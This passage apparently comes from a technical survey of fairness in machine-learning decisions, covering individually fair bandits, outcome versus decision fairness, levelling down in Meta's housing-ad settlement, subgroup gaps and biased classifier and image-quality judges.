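When the learner also sees information about each option, the number of rounds it needs depends on how the reward is related to that information. If the expected reward is a weighted sum of d features, the number grows only as a power of d. It can grow exponentially if the reward depends on several conditions all holding, for example that an applicant has a degree, a clean driving record and no past default. A fair learner has to recognize when it can't yet predict the reward accurately, and with rules of this kind that may happen exponentially many times.

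Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, study individual fairness between people instead. They use the condition of Dwork and colleagues, with a number L that sets how strict it is:

|π(approve | x) − π(approve | x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for every pair of people, where a smaller L is stricter. This rules out a threshold, so people near the cut-off get random decisions. Suppose applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance is the only feature. The best policies are then:

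| L | Best policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same probability for everyone | 50.0% |
| 1 | Approve with probability equal to the score | 66.7% |
| 2 | Probability rises from 0 at a score of 0.25 to 1 at 0.75 | 72.9% |
| 4 | Probability rises from 0 at a score of 0.375 to 1 at 0.625 | 74.5% |
| No limit | Approve every score above 0.5 | 75.0% |

For L ≥ 1, the loss is 1/(12L²), so doubling L cuts it to a quarter. Xue and colleagues prove that under their conditions the loss generally shrinks in proportion to 1/L² once L is large enough. The width of the zone of random decisions is proportional to 1/L. The two options are nearly equally good inside that zone, so the loss from a wrong decision there is at most proportional to 1/L.

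The regret from learning the best fair policy depends on the number of features, d. With one to three features, regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T, as it does for an ordinary learner in the same setting. With four or more, it grows faster, like T^((d−2)/(d−1)). After a million decisions, again leaving out constants, the regret is on the order of 1,000 with three features, 10,000 with four and 250,000 with eleven. It grows faster because the best approval probability at the borderline depends on how many strong and weak applicants lie nearby, so the program has to learn how people are distributed along the whole borderline, which has d − 1 dimensions. Xue and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for one common distance, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

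In typical cases, regret may grow more slowly than the worst-case rate. In simulations with four features and symmetrical data, it grew at close to the √T rate. It came near the worst-case rate on data designed so that the best policy varied along the borderline.

The experiments on real data compressed each person's record into three features and ran for 32,768 rounds. Loosening L from 0.25 to 4 raised accuracy from 74.31% to 76.76% on Adult and from 54.01% to 57.47% on an employment dataset. Predicting a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate on the usual version of Adult, so these policies learned little there, and the gain probably understates how much accuracy a better model would lose under strict individual fairness.

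### When fair decisions lead to unfair outcomes

These trade-offs all concern fairness in decisions, but equal decisions can still lead to unequal results. Bian and colleagues call fairness in decisions action fairness and fairness in results outcome fairness. In an entrepreneurship training programme they analysed, one group's chance of getting an internship was almost 20% below another's. Such a difference can arise even with equal admission, for example if some participants lack transport or have to care for relatives.

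Suppose applicants with the same file have these chances of finding work:

| | Admitted | Not admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Group B | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At any equal admission rate, B does worse than A, so equal results require a higher admission rate in B. The best equal result comes from admitting everyone in B and only a third of A, which gives both groups a 0.4 chance. No policy equalizes both admission rates and results. That would be possible only if A did better under one decision and B under the other, or if the groups did equally well under one of them, since some common admission rate would then balance the two differences.

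When the goals conflict, Bian and colleagues look for policies where neither kind of fairness can be improved without worsening the other, and among these they favour policies with a high reward. In tests on the training programme and on motor insurance records, they report more fairness of both kinds than competing methods, with a modest loss of revenue. The designer still has to choose which outcome matters and have data on it. Pichler (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, describes a lending case in which two groups have the same approval rate but one receives much less credit in total, so whether the lending looks fair depends on which outcome is measured.

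### Constant predictions and missing classes

A policy that gives everyone the same answer has no parity gap, and Hu and Rangwala's models with the smallest gaps on Adult and COMPAS came close to doing this. Fairness usually doesn't require losing that much accuracy. For the ten applicants, approving everyone is right 52% of the time in expectation, while closing the gap with one extra loan keeps accuracy at 72%, so a constant policy there means that training failed.

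The check takes almost no work. It involves comparing the model's accuracy with that of the best constant prediction, and looking at each group's approval rate as well as the gap. A stronger remedy is to require a minimum true positive rate in every group, which rules out refusing everyone, and a maximum false positive rate, which rules out approving everyone. But the bank then needs to know who would have repaid, including among the people it refused.

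With many classes, the same failure can affect one class at a time. A class that the model never predicts counts as a gap of zero, which probably made the reward-trained models of Eshuijs and colleagues look fairer than they were. If ten professions each have a gap of 0.10, the average falls to 0.08 when the model stops predicting two of them.

To prevent this, a developer can publish the true positive rates next to the gaps and count a class with no correct predictions as a failure. A stronger safeguard is to include a minimum rate for every class in the reward, but rare classes provide little data, which makes measurements noisy. If a profession has 20 women and 20 men and the true positive rate is 50% for both, the measured gap still has a standard deviation of about 0.16 by chance.

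### Levelling down

A gap also closes when the better-off group's results get worse. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) describes a classifier that makes more errors in group A than in group B. Replacing some of B's decisions with random ones equalises the error rates by making B's decisions less accurate, without changing any of A's. In offline learning, a negative group weight has a similar effect.

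In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements. For each advertisement, its system compares the mix of people who see it with the mix of people eligible to see it. The settlement defines "variance" as half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's shares of the two audiences. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and men get 400 views and women 600, the variance is 0.1. The variance by gender must be below 0.1 for 91.7% of advertisements with at least 1,000 views.

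*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that Meta could meet this target without giving anyone more opportunities. Cutting women's views of an advertisement from 600 to 400 reduces the variance to zero without showing it to any additional men. Meta could also show it repeatedly to the same men, because the target counts views rather than people. And it could leave the largest campaigns unchanged, since an advertisement with a thousand views counts as much as one with a million.

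Meta may not have used all of these loopholes in the terms. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical advertisements, one with the system and one without. The system reduced the variance but reached fewer people for the same money. They then tested an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so at least part of the loss in reach came from the method rather than the goal.

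Paired tests like these reveal levelling down, but they require running everything twice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses preventing it by requiring equal expected benefits while also requiring that no group fall below the level it would have had without any fairness requirement. This can make equality unattainable. If the best reminder times give collection rates of 0.80 in A and 0.70 in B, and neither rate can rise, the gap of 0.10 remains because A's rate isn't allowed to fall. The designer then has to accept the gap or find something that helps B directly, such as a different kind of reminder.

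### Gaps within groups

Two large groups can be balanced overall even when the subgroups within them are not. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants who are young women, older women, young men and older men. It approves all the young women and all the older men, and refuses everyone else. The approval rate is 50% for women, for men, for younger people and for older people, so the gap is zero under a reward that compares the sexes and the age groups separately. The image rewards that score gender and race separately have the same weakness.

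One remedy is to compare every combination of characteristics, but the groups soon become too small to give reliable approval rates. Six yes-or-no characteristics make 64 combinations, so 10,000 applicants spread evenly would leave about 156 people in each. Even a policy that approves each person with probability 0.5 would then typically show a difference of about 0.19 between the highest and lowest approval rates by chance. If a program were trained on this largest difference, much of its reward would be noise. A developer can limit the comparison to combinations chosen in advance, or set a minimum size for each, but any unfairness in the combinations left out goes unmeasured.

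### Biased judges

Many fairness rewards depend on a classifier's labels, so the classifier's errors affect what the program learns. Suppose a classifier labels one in five pictures of women as men and makes no other mistakes. An image generator gets the full reward for balance when the classifier labels half of its pictures as women. But 62.5% of the pictures then actually show women, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

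If the developer knows the error rate is 20%, they can correct the count by dividing it by 0.8. Estimating that rate to within about 4 percentage points takes around 400 hand-labelled pictures of women. Training changes the pictures, which can change the error rate, so someone has to repeat the labelling.

The models that score image quality can also be biased. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several widely used ones in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They started with pictures of people from different groups and neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the quality score, without changing the generator. The table shows how often a picture of a person who was not White became one that their classifier labelled White.

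| Quality score | Share that became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

White people in the pictures overwhelmingly stayed White. Another score, PickScore, increased the share of sexualised pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

Abdel Magid and colleagues looked for the cause by scoring sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". For occupations, scores tended to be higher for whichever gender is more common in that job in US employment statistics.

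These experiments changed the noise for single pictures and did not train a policy, so they don't show how large the effect would be after policy-gradient training. The classifier that labelled race also used CLIP, one of the models under test, and may share its errors. Still, if a quality score gives one group higher scores, a developer who adds it to a fairness reward can expect the two to conflict. Part of the fairness weight λ is then needed to offset the difference in scores.

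The matched-picture test can catch this before training if someone has made suitable sets. The pictures in a set always differ in more than race or gender, and small differences in background or jewellery can also affect the score. After training, a second classifier that was not used in the reward is a useful check. Such a check showed that the gains from larger image sets were specific to CLIP. It takes little extra computation, but it can miss errors that both classifiers learned from similar data. Only people judging a sample themselves can find those errors, and a sample large enough to measure small gaps is expensive.
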